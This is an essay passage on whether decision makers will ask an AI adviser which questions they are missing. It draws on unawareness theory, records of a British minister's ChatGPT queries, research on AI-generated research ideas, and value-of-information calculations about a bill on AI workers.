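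One way to supply a standard is to put it in the request. The forum thread *first and last questions for gpt 5* is about an imagined research group whose AI begins to give extremely good answers. One contributor proposes asking which question would be best "according to the goals of the research group", and suggests giving a trustworthy model a description of those goals. The ministers could do the same with the government's goals, so the adviser would no longer have to guess whose benefit they meant, at least where the goals were clear and didn't conflict. But a government that had never considered whether AI workers' interests count would probably have no stated goal about them, and the adviser would need to notice the gap and ask about it before it could rank the questions.

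## Whether the principal will think to ask

A well-worded request helps only if somebody makes it. Wei Dai raised this problem in the exchange about the $1 billion, soon after suggesting that the AI could supply the questions. Dai doubted that key decision makers, including the public, would think to ask an AI such things or trust its answers by default.

The chance s that the adviser raises a question the ministers would otherwise have missed can't be higher than the chance that one of them asks it which questions to consider. If ministers ask this before only half of their important decisions, working on the agenda now keeps at least half its value, however good the adviser is.

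### Unsure and unaware

The ministers know they are unsure whether AI workers suffer, so they can ask. But perhaps no minister has ever thought that a company could copy its workers overnight and outvote everyone else. Economists call this *unawareness*, which means not having a possibility in mind at all. Unlike uncertainty, which tends to bother people, unawareness gives them no sense that anything is missing.

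*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone who signs a contract to have a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway. The example comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who had failed to foresee this when planning his own home. Hart is an authority on contracts, but his expertise evidently didn't prevent the oversight.

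Another of their examples is a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS and had not foreseen that such a disease might exist. If somebody had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known at once that she didn't know. Hearing the question would have turned her unawareness into ordinary ignorance, and a list of questions could do the same for the ministers.

The economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini had earlier proposed a formal definition: a person is unaware of something if they don't know it and don't know that they don't know it. To write this in symbols, let an event E be the set of possible states of the world in which some statement is true. Let K(E) be the set of states in which the person knows that E has happened, and let ¬ mean "not". The person is then unaware of E in the states

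U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E),

where ∩ means that both conditions hold.

Dekel and colleagues show what can go wrong with this approach by adapting a Sherlock Holmes story. A dog barks if a man breaks in, and a cat howls if a strange dog gets in. One night both are silent. Holmes infers that nobody came, but Watson doesn't notice that the silence means anything and still thinks a man, a dog or nobody might have been there. Watson doesn't know that a man broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he hasn't ruled out a man, and if there had been one, he would have known from the barking. By the definition, he is unaware of the man, even though he thinks a man might have been there.

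This seems right so far, but in this model Watson is unaware of the man only on the quiet night, and he is aware of the quiet night as a possibility. The model therefore implies that he is aware that he is unaware of the man, which is absurd. Nobody can think "I have never considered that a man might have broken in" without considering that possibility.

### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

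To avoid this result, Dekel and colleagues set out three conditions that any sensible account of unawareness should meet.

- If people are unaware of something, they don't know it, and they don't know that they don't know it.
- People never know, of any specific thing, that they are unaware of it.
- If people are unaware of something, they are also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models of knowledge usually add *necessitation*, the assumption that people know every tautology (a statement true in all possible states). Together, these four assumptions make unawareness impossible. Let C be the event that a company copies its workers to win an election, and suppose a minister is unaware of C.

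1. The minister is then also unaware of being unaware of C.
2. People don't know that they don't know the things they are unaware of. So the minister doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of C.
3. Nobody can ever know that they are unaware of C in particular. The statement "the minister doesn't know that she is unaware of C" is therefore true in every state, which makes it a tautology.
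4. The minister has failed to know a tautology, and necessitation rules that out.

If Ω is the set of all states and ∅ is the empty set, then U(C) ⊆ UU(C) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(C) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅. So there is no state in which the minister is unaware of C or any other event.

Giving up necessitation doesn't help much. Dekel and colleagues assume only that people who know one thing also know whatever follows from it, and prove that anyone who is unaware of even one thing then knows nothing. They also try a very mild assumption, that people who are aware of a possibility know obvious truths about it, such as "if companies copy their workers, then companies copy their workers". In a standard model, this implies that a person who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

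People do overlook some things while knowing others, so the fault must lie in the models. Dekel and colleagues trace it to the list of possible states, which standard models use both as the economist's description of the world and as the person's own. If a minister has never thought of copying, her description should not include it, either as true or as false. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) built a more general model that allows several people to be unaware of different things. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) keeps the standard model but revises necessitation, arguing that someone who is really unaware of something would violate it anyway.

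In practice, a minister who wants to work out the value of information of a question has to list the possible answers and estimate how each would change the law. She can do this for suffering but not for copying, because copying isn't on her list of questions. Her calculations could therefore all be correct and still not show that the most valuable question is missing.

### Knowing that something is missing

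This objection to the meta-question has a gap. Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that Watson could know there is *something* he is unaware of, but unreasonable that he could know exactly which event it is. Their conditions apply to each specific thing, so they rule out a minister knowing "I am unaware that companies could copy their workers", but not "There are important things about this bill that I haven't thought of."

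Asking the meta-question requires only that general knowledge, and any minister who has been in office for a few months has good evidence for it. Earlier bills will have gone wrong in ways that nobody in the room foresaw. The minister can't say what she has missed this time, but finding that out is the adviser's job.

Plato's dialogue *Meno* contains an old puzzle of this kind. Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, and how they would recognise it if they found it. The ministers can get round the difficulty of looking by handing the search to someone else. "Something important about this bill that we have missed" is a hopeless description for ministers to search by, but an adviser who knows the subject can use it. Recognising one good question is usually easy as well, as it would have been for the doctor who heard of AIDS. (Recognising that the whole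 list is good is much harder.)

Even a suspicion is enough reason to ask, because asking takes so little time. Suppose that making the request and reading the reply takes an hour, and that overlooking an important question would take the ministry 10,000 hours to repair. The minister should then make the request if she thinks there is a better than 1 in 10,000 chance that the list will include such a question in time to avoid that work.

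The meta-question is also much easier to remember than the questions it replaces. Somebody has to think separately of asking about copying, property and an expiry date for the law, and a bill on another subject would need different questions. "What should I be asking?" applies to any bill, so a cabinet office could print it on every cover sheet and nobody would have to think of it again.

In a government, only one person has to think to ask. If each person working on the bill has a 2% chance of doing so, independently of the others, a group of 20 has a 33% chance that at least one will, and a group of 200 has a 98% chance. Colleagues share training and habits, so these figures are too optimistic, but a large organisation still has a big advantage over a lone decision maker.

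### Where the objection still holds

Principals who don't know which questions they are missing can still ask an adviser what to ask, but confidence that they have missed nothing can stop them. In the *Meno*, a boy is sure that doubling the sides of a square will double its area, and he has no reason to look for another answer until Socrates shows him, by questioning him, that he is wrong. A minister who is just as sure that her bill covers everything won't ask for a list of what it leaves out.

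Somebody also has to ask about the right subject. The labour minister might ask what she should be asking about wages and get an excellent list, while the danger to elections falls under another ministry that has no bill to prepare and so no occasion to ask. The most neglected subjects may have no bill at all. If companies' licence agreements already treat AI workers as ordinary software, those agreements could settle who owns the workers without any minister noticing that there was a decision to make. A minister could instead ask what the government should be asking about any subject at all, but questions about AI workers would then have to compete for a place on the list with questions about pensions, floods and war.

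The ministers also need to ask early, because some choices are hard to undo. If the law gives AI workers the vote, the ministers may not realize that copying those workers adds voters until the copies have decided an election. If they asked the adviser then, it would still give them a good list of questions, but the new majority could block action on most of them.

The request also has to come from someone who can act on the answer. Suppose a junior official asks, and the adviser puts copying at the top of the list. If the official's note goes through four layers of management, each with a 70% chance of passing the point on, the minister has a 24% chance of seeing it. Even if she sees it, she may distrust a warning that came from a machine. Dai also includes the public, which makes this harder, because millions of people decide a referendum and few of them will ask anyone. A newspaper or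 a party could ask on their behalf, but voters would have to trust both that organisation and its adviser.

Dai thought an AI with good strategic judgement could help decision makers see and trust its advice. It might, for instance, tell the junior official whom to approach and which facts the minister could check for herself. But the official would first have to consult it.

### What people ask now

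In March 2025 the British government released the questions that Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for AI policy, had put to ChatGPT in his official role. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions, none of which was about what he should be asking. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which of them had the most listeners. He asked twice what digital inclusion means, and he asked for simple explanations of antimatter and of "quantum". The remaining question, about policy, was why small and medium-sized businesses in the UK were so slow to adopt AI.

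It would be unfair to make much of this. A minister has civil servants for difficult questions, and the models of the time were far weaker than today's, so looking up definitions may have been a sensible use of them. The log is also incomplete, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had refused to release the full history on the grounds that separating official from other use would cost too much. Kyle could have asked ChatGPT other questions in private.

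The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that none of its other ministers had used ChatGPT in an official capacity. The Office for National Statistics stated in *FOI reference*, its 2025 reply to a similar request, that Ian Diamond, the National Statistician, did not use Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude. These requests may themselves discourage people from asking an AI for advice. A minister who knows that journalists can obtain her prompts might not want a written list of the problems her AI adviser warned her about, especially if she planned to ignore some of them.

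Studies of ordinary users cover far more people but reveal little about how often they ask an AI which questions to ask. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that 49% of messages asked for advice or information, 40% gave the AI a task and 11% expressed thoughts or feelings. Among work messages, 56% gave the AI a task. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) has a similar category of "asking", which covers any request for information, advice, explanation or evaluation that supports understanding or a decision. "What is the capital of Peru?" and "What have I failed to consider?" would both count as asking. The 49% is therefore only an upper limit on the share of messages that make the second kind of request, and the true figure could be tiny.

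People are at least used to seeking advice from AI. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) surveyed 121 people, of whom 45% asked chatbots about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week and only 12% never did. Most of them were frequent chatbot users, so the general public probably asks less. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's chatbot-comparison site, where analysts found that advice was one of the four main uses in more than 175,000 conversations.

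A minister who asks an AI for advice once may not go on to improve her request after each reply. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, contrasts chatbots, which let people go back and forth, with search engines, where a person types a query and reads the answer. But in the healthcare experiment reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), 81.5% of patients' conversations with a chatbot consisted of one message and one reply. Across 956 visits, patients sent an average of about 1.25 messages each. Two-thirds of the messages were about symptoms, and most of the rest were about topics such as treatments, tests and how to get care. A patient with a sore throat has less reason to continue than a minister with a bill, but many people still seem to use chatbots like search engines, asking one question and reading one answer.

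The forum thread about a research group whose AI suddenly gives superb answers is a more direct test, because its author asked people what the group should ask. One of the four sets of proposals in the replies includes the meta-question. The person who proposed it listed it second, after asking which available action would best serve the group's goals, and also suggested asking the AI how to write good questions. The other three sets consist of a detailed technical project on detecting minds and their wants, a pair of questions about human values and AI alignment, and a general rule to ask things with easily checkable answers.

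Four replies prove very little, but most of these people went straight to questions of their own, even though they were interested in AI and had been told to think about exactly this problem. Busy ministers would probably do so more often. However, the thread did produce the meta-question, and anyone in the imaginary research group who read the thread could have used it.

### Advisers that speak first

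If the adviser raises important questions unprompted, the ministers don't need to think of asking for them. AI systems already do a modest version of this. When Kyle asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, ChatGPT gave ten reasons and also suggested solutions he hadn't asked for, including grants, training and awareness campaigns. But it kept the assumption in his question that adoption should speed up, and didn't suggest asking whether that would be good for those businesses.

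To volunteer advice, an adviser also needs some contact with the decision. An adviser that only hears about podcasts has no opening to mention property rights, and one that a minister never consults can't volunteer anything. Giving the adviser access to draft bills and letting it send comments unprompted would help. It would then need to limit its comments, because a minister who receives forty warnings about every bill will soon stop reading them.

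How readily an AI system volunteers information depends partly on its maker's rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, forbids them to steer users in pursuit of their own agenda. The October 2025 version counts hiding relevant facts as steering, along with "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". An adviser that knew about the copying problem would clearly break this rule if it kept quiet so that AI workers would gain power. If it kept quiet only because nobody had raised the subject, it would have no agenda, and the rule doesn't obviously apply.

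Some of OpenAI's examples encourage the model to supply a question. When a user asks whether to leave a partner, the model should not decide for them. In the recommended reply, it asks what felt different when their feelings began to change. Other examples discourage it from bringing up moral questions. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply provides one, and OpenAI marks insisting on ethical questions first as a violation.

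Both rules are reasonable for a general assistant, since few people want a moral lecture with their business plan. But suppose a minister asks for a clause that lets companies own their AI workers. The adviser could just draft it, as in the tobacco company case, or first point out that nobody has considered whether the workers suffer. Whether that remark is a relevant fact or a moral lecture depends on how much the suffering of AI workers matters, which is one of the questions the ministers need to consider.

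Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also change some of the defaults. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and acknowledges that the person using it may not know about the instruction. A contractor who built the government's adviser could tell it to answer only the questions it is asked, perhaps after complaints about long replies, and the ministers might never learn why it had stopped raising new questions.

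### Whether writing the rules sets the agenda

Rules about what an AI adviser volunteers set part of the agenda in advance. OpenAI's rules already sort moral questions into groups. The model should generally give relevant context without taking a side when asked whether euthanasia should be legal, but when asked the same about slavery, it should clearly state that slavery is wrong, because it violates fundamental human rights. The ownership of AI workers could belong in either group. The passage mentions only human rights, so somebody will have to decide whether the exception for slavery extends to beings that aren't human. That decision would affect what millions of users, including the ministers, hear when they ask about AI workers.

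OpenAI considers leaving the decision to a sufficiently capable AI and rejects the idea. The company accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but says that in ethics, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate where the boundaries should lie, and the model would draw them. An AI company has an obvious interest in keeping control of its products, but the argument doesn't depend on that. An adviser can tell the ministers what follows from caring about AI workers, and it may persuade them to care, but somebody still has to choose how hard it should try to persuade them.

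This argument supports having people write the rules, but not necessarily years ahead. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to cover how its models should behave zero to three months from now, and revises it often. In December 2025, for example, it added principles for users under 18 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). The people who write the version that the ministers' adviser follows will have capable AI systems, and can ask them which rules about volunteering information would work best.

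The people who write a model's rules would have to think of telling it to raise neglected questions, so the original objection still applies, but to far fewer people. According to OpenAI, dozens of people have contributed text to its rules. If they include a good rule for this, every minister who consults the model benefits, including those who have never heard of asking an AI which questions to ask. If they leave it out, or a contractor switches it off, ministers again depend on someone in the room to ask.

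## How well AI systems find questions nobody gave them

Asking an AI adviser which questions to ask, or requiring it to raise them unprompted, helps only if the adviser can come up with questions that the ministers missed. AI systems are now excellent at research tasks that people set for them, but there is less evidence on whether they are as good at setting the tasks.

An AI adviser needs three abilities to help with the bill on AI workers. *Answering* means responding to a question someone has posed, such as whether a minimum wage for AI workers would cut investment. *Choosing* means picking among known questions, such as deciding that ministers should spend their week on ownership rather than wages. *Forming* means coming up with a question that is on nobody's list.

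Some new questions need only existing concepts. For example, combining two well-known facts, that companies can copy software and that citizens vote, reveals a danger to elections. Other questions need a concept that doesn't exist yet. In *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?*, the historian Dan Cohen (2026) gives the example of Benoît Mandelbrot, who asked in 1967 how long the coast of Britain is. A shorter ruler follows more of the inlets and gives a longer measurement, so there is no single right length. Mandelbrot instead described coastlines using the idea of a shape whose small parts resemble the whole, and fractal geometry grew out of that idea.

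### Problems that people posed

The famous conjectures that AI systems proved in late 2026 were ones people had posed decades earlier. Cohen made the same point in February about the mathematical problems AI had solved by then, a "preposterously large number" of which came from Paul Erdős. Cohen classes such work as what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, which is solving puzzles within a framework that a discipline already accepts.

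I would be a mistake to conclude that the systems only answer.

Proving a decades-old conjecture means breaking it into smaller claims, guessing which of them are true, and sometimes defining a new kind of object. People supplied the conjecture but not those smaller questions. A smaller question is a good one if it helps to prove the conjecture, but an adviser asked "What have we missed about this bill?" has no such test for the questions it suggests.

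Cohen suspects that a language model built in 1966 and trained on everything written before that year would not have been curious about the length of Britain's coast. That may be right, but the essay offers no experiment, and Mandelbrot's paper quotes a clue that was already in print, a remark that the left bank of the Vistula would be ten, a hundred or even a thousand times longer if measured more precisely. On Kuhn's account, new questions arise when people repeatedly encounter anomalies like this one. A system that reads everything will encounter many anomalies, and the hard part is recognizing which ones matter.

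Cohen suggests building tools for that purpose, such as one that scans the work on a subject and reports what nobody has studied. That would suit the ministers well, but its reports might lean towards subjects with plenty of data. Cohen cites a study in *Nature* by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, who found that AI tools increase the impact of individual scientists while drawing science as a whole towards the areas richest in data. The tool might therefore favour questions about wages, on which governments publish statistics every month, over questions about what an AI worker might own, on which they have none.

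### What it means for Claude to lead research

AI companies are an obvious place to look for systems that set their own goals, because they use AI heavily in their own research. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much of that research AI performs. Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

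*Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a six-level scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Work counts as led by AI, the second-highest level, when a person sets a high-level goal, Claude does most of the work from start to finish, and people supervise, check and make the final decisions. In Anthropic's example, a data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and writes up the result. None of the work that Anthropic measured reached full autonomy.

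An AI that leads in this sense is mostly answering questions people have given it. The share rose very quickly, from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but it could reach 100% with people still choosing every goal.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude sped up the code that trains a small AI model threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. That task had a fixed goal, but Anthropic still saw large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals.

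In Anthropic's account, the closest example of an AI finding its own questions is a project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

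Anthropic has also run a test that comes closer to measuring how well models choose what to work on. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. They showed various models only the work up to each moment and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

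Beating a choice that turned out badly is fairly easy, so the rise is more informative than the level. With 129 cases, each figure could also be off by about eight points. The researcher had already decided what to investigate. Still, a long investigation consists largely of choices like the ones tested, and a system that keeps improving at them may well become good at choosing what to investigate too.

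Records of everyday use show that people usually do the planning themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool, in which people typically decided what to do and Claude decided how. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that high-level planning was a small part of what OpenAI's research agents did. These figures are weak evidence about AI's ability to plan, because people may keep the planning for themselves whether or not an AI could do it.

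### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Experiments on research ideas test more directly how well AI systems form questions. In 2024 Chenglei Si and co-authors had experts compare ideas from people with ideas from an AI system, without knowing which were which. The ideas were about natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system looked up related papers, produced 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The experts rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones.

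Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested how good the ideas were in practice. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from the researcher's preferred topics. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI system. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. They could adjust details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results blind. The average scores, out of ten, were as follows.

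| Measure | Human ideas, as proposed | AI ideas, as proposed | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started ahead on all four measures but finished behind on all of them. With only 43 projects, the final differences between the two groups could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further, because they dropped significantly more on every measure.

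The tournament may explain part of the fall. A system that writes thousands of ideas and keeps those that look best will keep some that only look good. If half of the variation in ideas' scores on paper is unrelated to their real quality, about half of a winner's lead over the average idea should disappear once somebody tries it. People also choose among their own ideas, but they have far fewer to choose from.

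The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the final ranking is poor evidence about the systems of late 2026. The findings about the judges are less dated. Experts' scores for a proposal were mostly a weak guide to its scores after someone had carried it out, and the AI ideas that had excited them most tended to do somewhat worse. A list of questions could likewise impress the ministers' best officials but be of little use.

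### Where the AI ideas cluster

In a newer paper, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), Chen, Zhao and Cohan compared the kinds of ideas that models and human researchers have. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They gave the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers to nine models and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted all the ideas, human and AI, by the kind of gap they set out to fill and the kind of method they used.

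Only 12.1% of the human ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Similarly, 5.1% of the human ideas mainly combined existing approaches, compared with 22.5% to 38.7% of the AI ideas. People more often explained or measured something, pointed out a risk or built a tool. Judged individually, the better models' ideas did well. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored slightly higher than the human papers for identifying a precise obstacle.

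The set-up probably exaggerates the gap between the models and the human authors. The prompt told the models to look for gaps across the papers they were given, which may have steered them toward connecting those papers. The human authors had also read far more than a handful of abstracts, and many of them had presumably seen an experiment fail before they came up with their ideas. Nobody carried out the AI ideas, and stronger models have appeared since.

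Even so, the pattern suggests that, of the ministers' blind spots, an adviser would find the danger to elections more easily than the question of whether the law should lapse after twenty years. Models produce many ideas that connect one fact to another, and the danger to elections connects a fact about software to a fact about voting. To ask whether the law should lapse, an adviser has to doubt the assumption that laws stay in force until somebody repeals them, and a model that keeps looking for connections might do that late or never.

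### Four chatbots and a war

Forming a useful question also means wording it so that the answer will help. *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025) describes a trial at the forecasting company Good Judgment, where Ryan Adler leads the question-writing team. The company used a detailed prompt from one of his colleagues to ask four chatbots for forecasting questions about Russia's war in Ukraine, and all four disappointed him.

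- ChatGPT's questions often concerned action by the United Nations, which Russia can veto in the Security Council.
- Gemini's assumed that exact casualty figures and locations would be available.
- One of Claude's turned on a 50% threshold for sanctions, with no way of measuring sanctions as a percentage.
- Many of Grok's could be settled only long after the fighting had ended.

Each of these faults can reduce the value of information to almost nothing. Forecasters already nearly know the outcome of a vote that Russia will veto. Nobody can answer a question that depends on missing data or an undefined percentage, and an answer that arrives after the war can't change how anyone conducts it. The ministers could get questions with the same faults, such as one about the exact number of AI workers who suffer.

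This evidence is one expert's impressions, without scores, from one prompt in late 2025. Adler writes such questions for a living and was pleased to find the AI systems lacking, though he expects them to improve. The faults look easy to fix in conversation. If a minister replied "we can't measure that", a capable adviser could propose something measurable, but no such reply would alert the adviser to a subject that never came up.

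### Research within a fixed set of concepts

Hadshar and colleagues suggest that AI may automate research within fixed concepts before it can devise new ones, which raises a deeper doubt about AI's ability to form questions. They see this as a reason to work now on what they call foundational questions, even though these are further from any particular decision. Their examples include which AI systems to regard as entities at all, and whether the familiar disaster scenarios (AI takeover, catastrophic misuse, coups) are the main dangers or only the easiest to describe.

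For the bill, the doubtful concept might be "AI worker". The ministers use the term because companies do. But a company may run one trained model as 50,000 simultaneous copies, each lasting only for a ten-minute phone call. The worker could be the model, the copy or the call. Hadshar and colleagues list a very similar question under AI welfare, about what the thing with moral status would be.

An adviser could write a thousand careful pages on the pay, holidays and property of AI workers without asking what counts as one worker. A hundred times as much AI labour would produce a hundred thousand pages with the same omission. Someone who supplied a better concept would redirect all of that work. But Hadshar and colleagues say only that AI might become able to write such pages before it can question the concepts behind them, and they offer no experimental evidence.

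A good reply is that a question can be new to the ministers but already known to others. The puzzle about what counts as one AI worker, for example, is already in print, so an adviser could raise it after reading widely, without inventing a concept. Most of what a cabinet overlooks is probably like this. The reply is weaker for the long-run future, because the few dozen people in the field haven't written about much of it yet. It also depends on somebody having done the conceptual work first.

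The period of fixed concepts may also be short. Anthropic suggests that AI systems could acquire research taste, the judgement of which problems matter, after lacking it for a time, as happened with explaining jokes. It also says that most progress in AI comes from small steps, while ideas that change the whole approach arrive years apart. In the same article, Anthropic accepts that more data and computing might never produce the judgement of a great researcher, though it thinks a general stall in progress is unlikely. The company builds these systems and has an interest in optimism, but its measurements do show an upward trend.

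### Thinking without experiments

One could go further and argue that philosophy and strategy will speed up more than any other research. Bentham's Bulldog observed that philosophy needs few physical experiments, and a simple calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose a field spends a share t of its time waiting for experiments, which AI can't hurry, and the rest on thinking, which AI makes k times faster. The field as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

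1 / (t + (1 − t)/k).

If thinking becomes 100 times faster (k = 100), a laboratory science that spends half its time on experiments only about doubles its speed. A field that spends a twentieth of its time on experiments goes about 17 times faster, and one that needs none goes 100 times faster. The calculation is the same whether the thinking goes into answers or questions. On this view, an adviser could try out, drop and replace whole sets of concepts in the time a philosopher takes to write one paper.

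But experiments also catch mistakes. In the study by Si and colleagues, the AI ideas looked better than the human ones until somebody ran the code. Philosophical questions can't be tested that way, so an adviser working a hundred times faster might produce many attractive but useless concepts without it or the ministers noticing.

Trying to answer a question is a partial substitute for testing it by experiment. An adviser could draft a thousand candidate questions about the bill, work out a rough answer to each, and keep those whose answers would change the law. This turns part of forming questions into answering them, which is what AI systems do best. The adviser would probably find the danger to elections within minutes, since even a rough answer would show that one company could outvote the country.

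The method can only sort questions that the adviser is able to draft, so it will miss any concept that none of the thousand questions contains. That risk is bigger for this bill than for most, because people developed the concepts of "worker", "owner" and "voter" for beings with one body and one life. An adviser that learned these concepts from human writing will start with the same assumptions as the ministers.

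## What the adviser needs from the principal to rank questions

Even an adviser that could draft every question worth asking about the bill would still have to put them in order, because the ministers have time for only a few. The right order depends on what the ministers want, what they believe and what they think they can do. A request carries assumptions about all of these, which together make up its *framing*. The deeper objection to the meta-question is that the adviser's list will inherit the framing of whoever asked for it. A government that has never thought of AI workers as beings that matter would get an expert list of questions about productivity. (The philosophers who met the angel had the same trouble with the word "beneficial".)

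### The price of a question

Decision theorists have a standard way to calculate the value of information. They work out the expected payoff of choosing after hearing the answer, then subtract the expected payoff of the best choice made without it. In symbols, the value of a question Q is

V(Q) = Σⱼ P(j) × maxₐ E[u(a) | j] − maxₐ E[u(a)],

where j is a possible answer, P(j) is its probability, a is an option, u(a) is the payoff from choosing that option, and E means the expected value. The adviser therefore needs the principal's values (which fix u), some beliefs (which fix the probabilities) and a list of options to choose from.

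By this measure, a question has no value if no answer to it would change the choice. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of an ice-cream seller who can hire a stall at the beach. If he knows he is too lazy to hire it whatever the weather, a forecast has no value to him. They add that, to their knowledge, people have used the method only for questions of fact, assuming a single evaluation of every outcome.

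The adviser also needs to know the principal's attitude to risk. The simplest version of the formula measures value in money and treats a certain 10 as equal to an even chance of 20 or nothing. When the decision maker's attitude to risk is important, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against comparing questions from different decisions by their gain in expected utility.

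### Two rankings of the same questions

Suppose the government owns a translation company staffed by AI workers and must decide whether to expand it. Expansion earns 20 million if demand is strong, which has a probability of 0.7, and loses 10 million if demand is weak. Holding back earns nothing. The ministers can ask whether demand is strong or whether the workers suffer.

If they count profit alone:

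1. Expanding without asking anything is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11, so they expand.
2. If they ask about demand first, they expand only when it is strong, which is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14. The question is worth 14 − 11 = 3.
3. If they ask whether the workers suffer, they expand whatever the answer. The question is worth 0.

Now suppose that expansion would cause suffering if the workers can suffer, and that the ministers would give up 120 million to prevent that suffering. The probability that the workers can suffer is 0.2 and does not depend on demand.

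1. The expected loss from suffering is 0.2 × 120 = 24. Expanding is worth 11 − 24 = −13, so without asking anything they hold back and get 0.
2. If they ask about suffering first, they expand only when the workers don't suffer, which is worth 0.8 × 11 = 8.8. The question is worth 8.8.
3. If they ask about demand, even good news leaves expansion worth 20 − 24 = −4. They hold back whatever the answer, and the question is worth 0.

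The market and the workers were the same in both calculations. An honest adviser to a minister who counts only profit would rank the welfare question last without making any error in arithmetic.

The second ranking also shows why the adviser shouldn't value questions only one at a time. If the ministers learn that the workers don't suffer, the demand question is worth 3 again. The two questions together are worth 0.8 × 14 = 11.2, which is 2.4 more than the welfare question alone. An adviser that deleted every question with a value of 0 would lose that 2.4.

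### Facts the adviser can correct

The ministers' beliefs can also reverse the order. If they count suffering but put its chance at 1%, the demand question is worth about 3.4 and the welfare question about 1.1.

The ministers' odds are the easiest part of the framing to deal with, because the adviser doesn't have to accept them. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* describes an idea from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that people should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely than theirs to be true. If the adviser thinks 20% is a better estimate than 1%, it can tell the ministers and rank the questions accordingly. If it is nearly certain that the workers don't suffer, it should say so, and the ministers can drop the question.

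But it may be impossible to find out whether AI workers suffer, and the value of 8.8 applies only to an answer that is certain to be right. An answer that is right 90% of the time would be worth about 5.7. One that is right only 70% of the time would be worth nothing, because the ministers would hold back either way.

### Options nobody listed

Perhaps engineers could redesign the workers so that they can't suffer. While the only options are to expand or hold back, asking whether this is possible is worth exactly 0, because neither answer changes the payoff of either option. The formula can't measure the value of a question whose only use is to add an option.

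Suppose a redesign would cost 3 million and have an even chance of working. If it worked, expanding with redesigned workers would be worth 11 − 3 = 8 million. Committing to the redesign without asking would lose 4 million on average, since half the time the government would pay for it and still run the risk of suffering. Asking first would be worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 million.

If the answer is yes, the ministers can get 8 without asking anything more. The value of the welfare question falls from 8.8 to 2.4, because its answer can now only save the cost of an unnecessary redesign. The value of the demand question rises from 0 to 3.9, making it the more valuable of the two, even though the ministers care about suffering as much as before.

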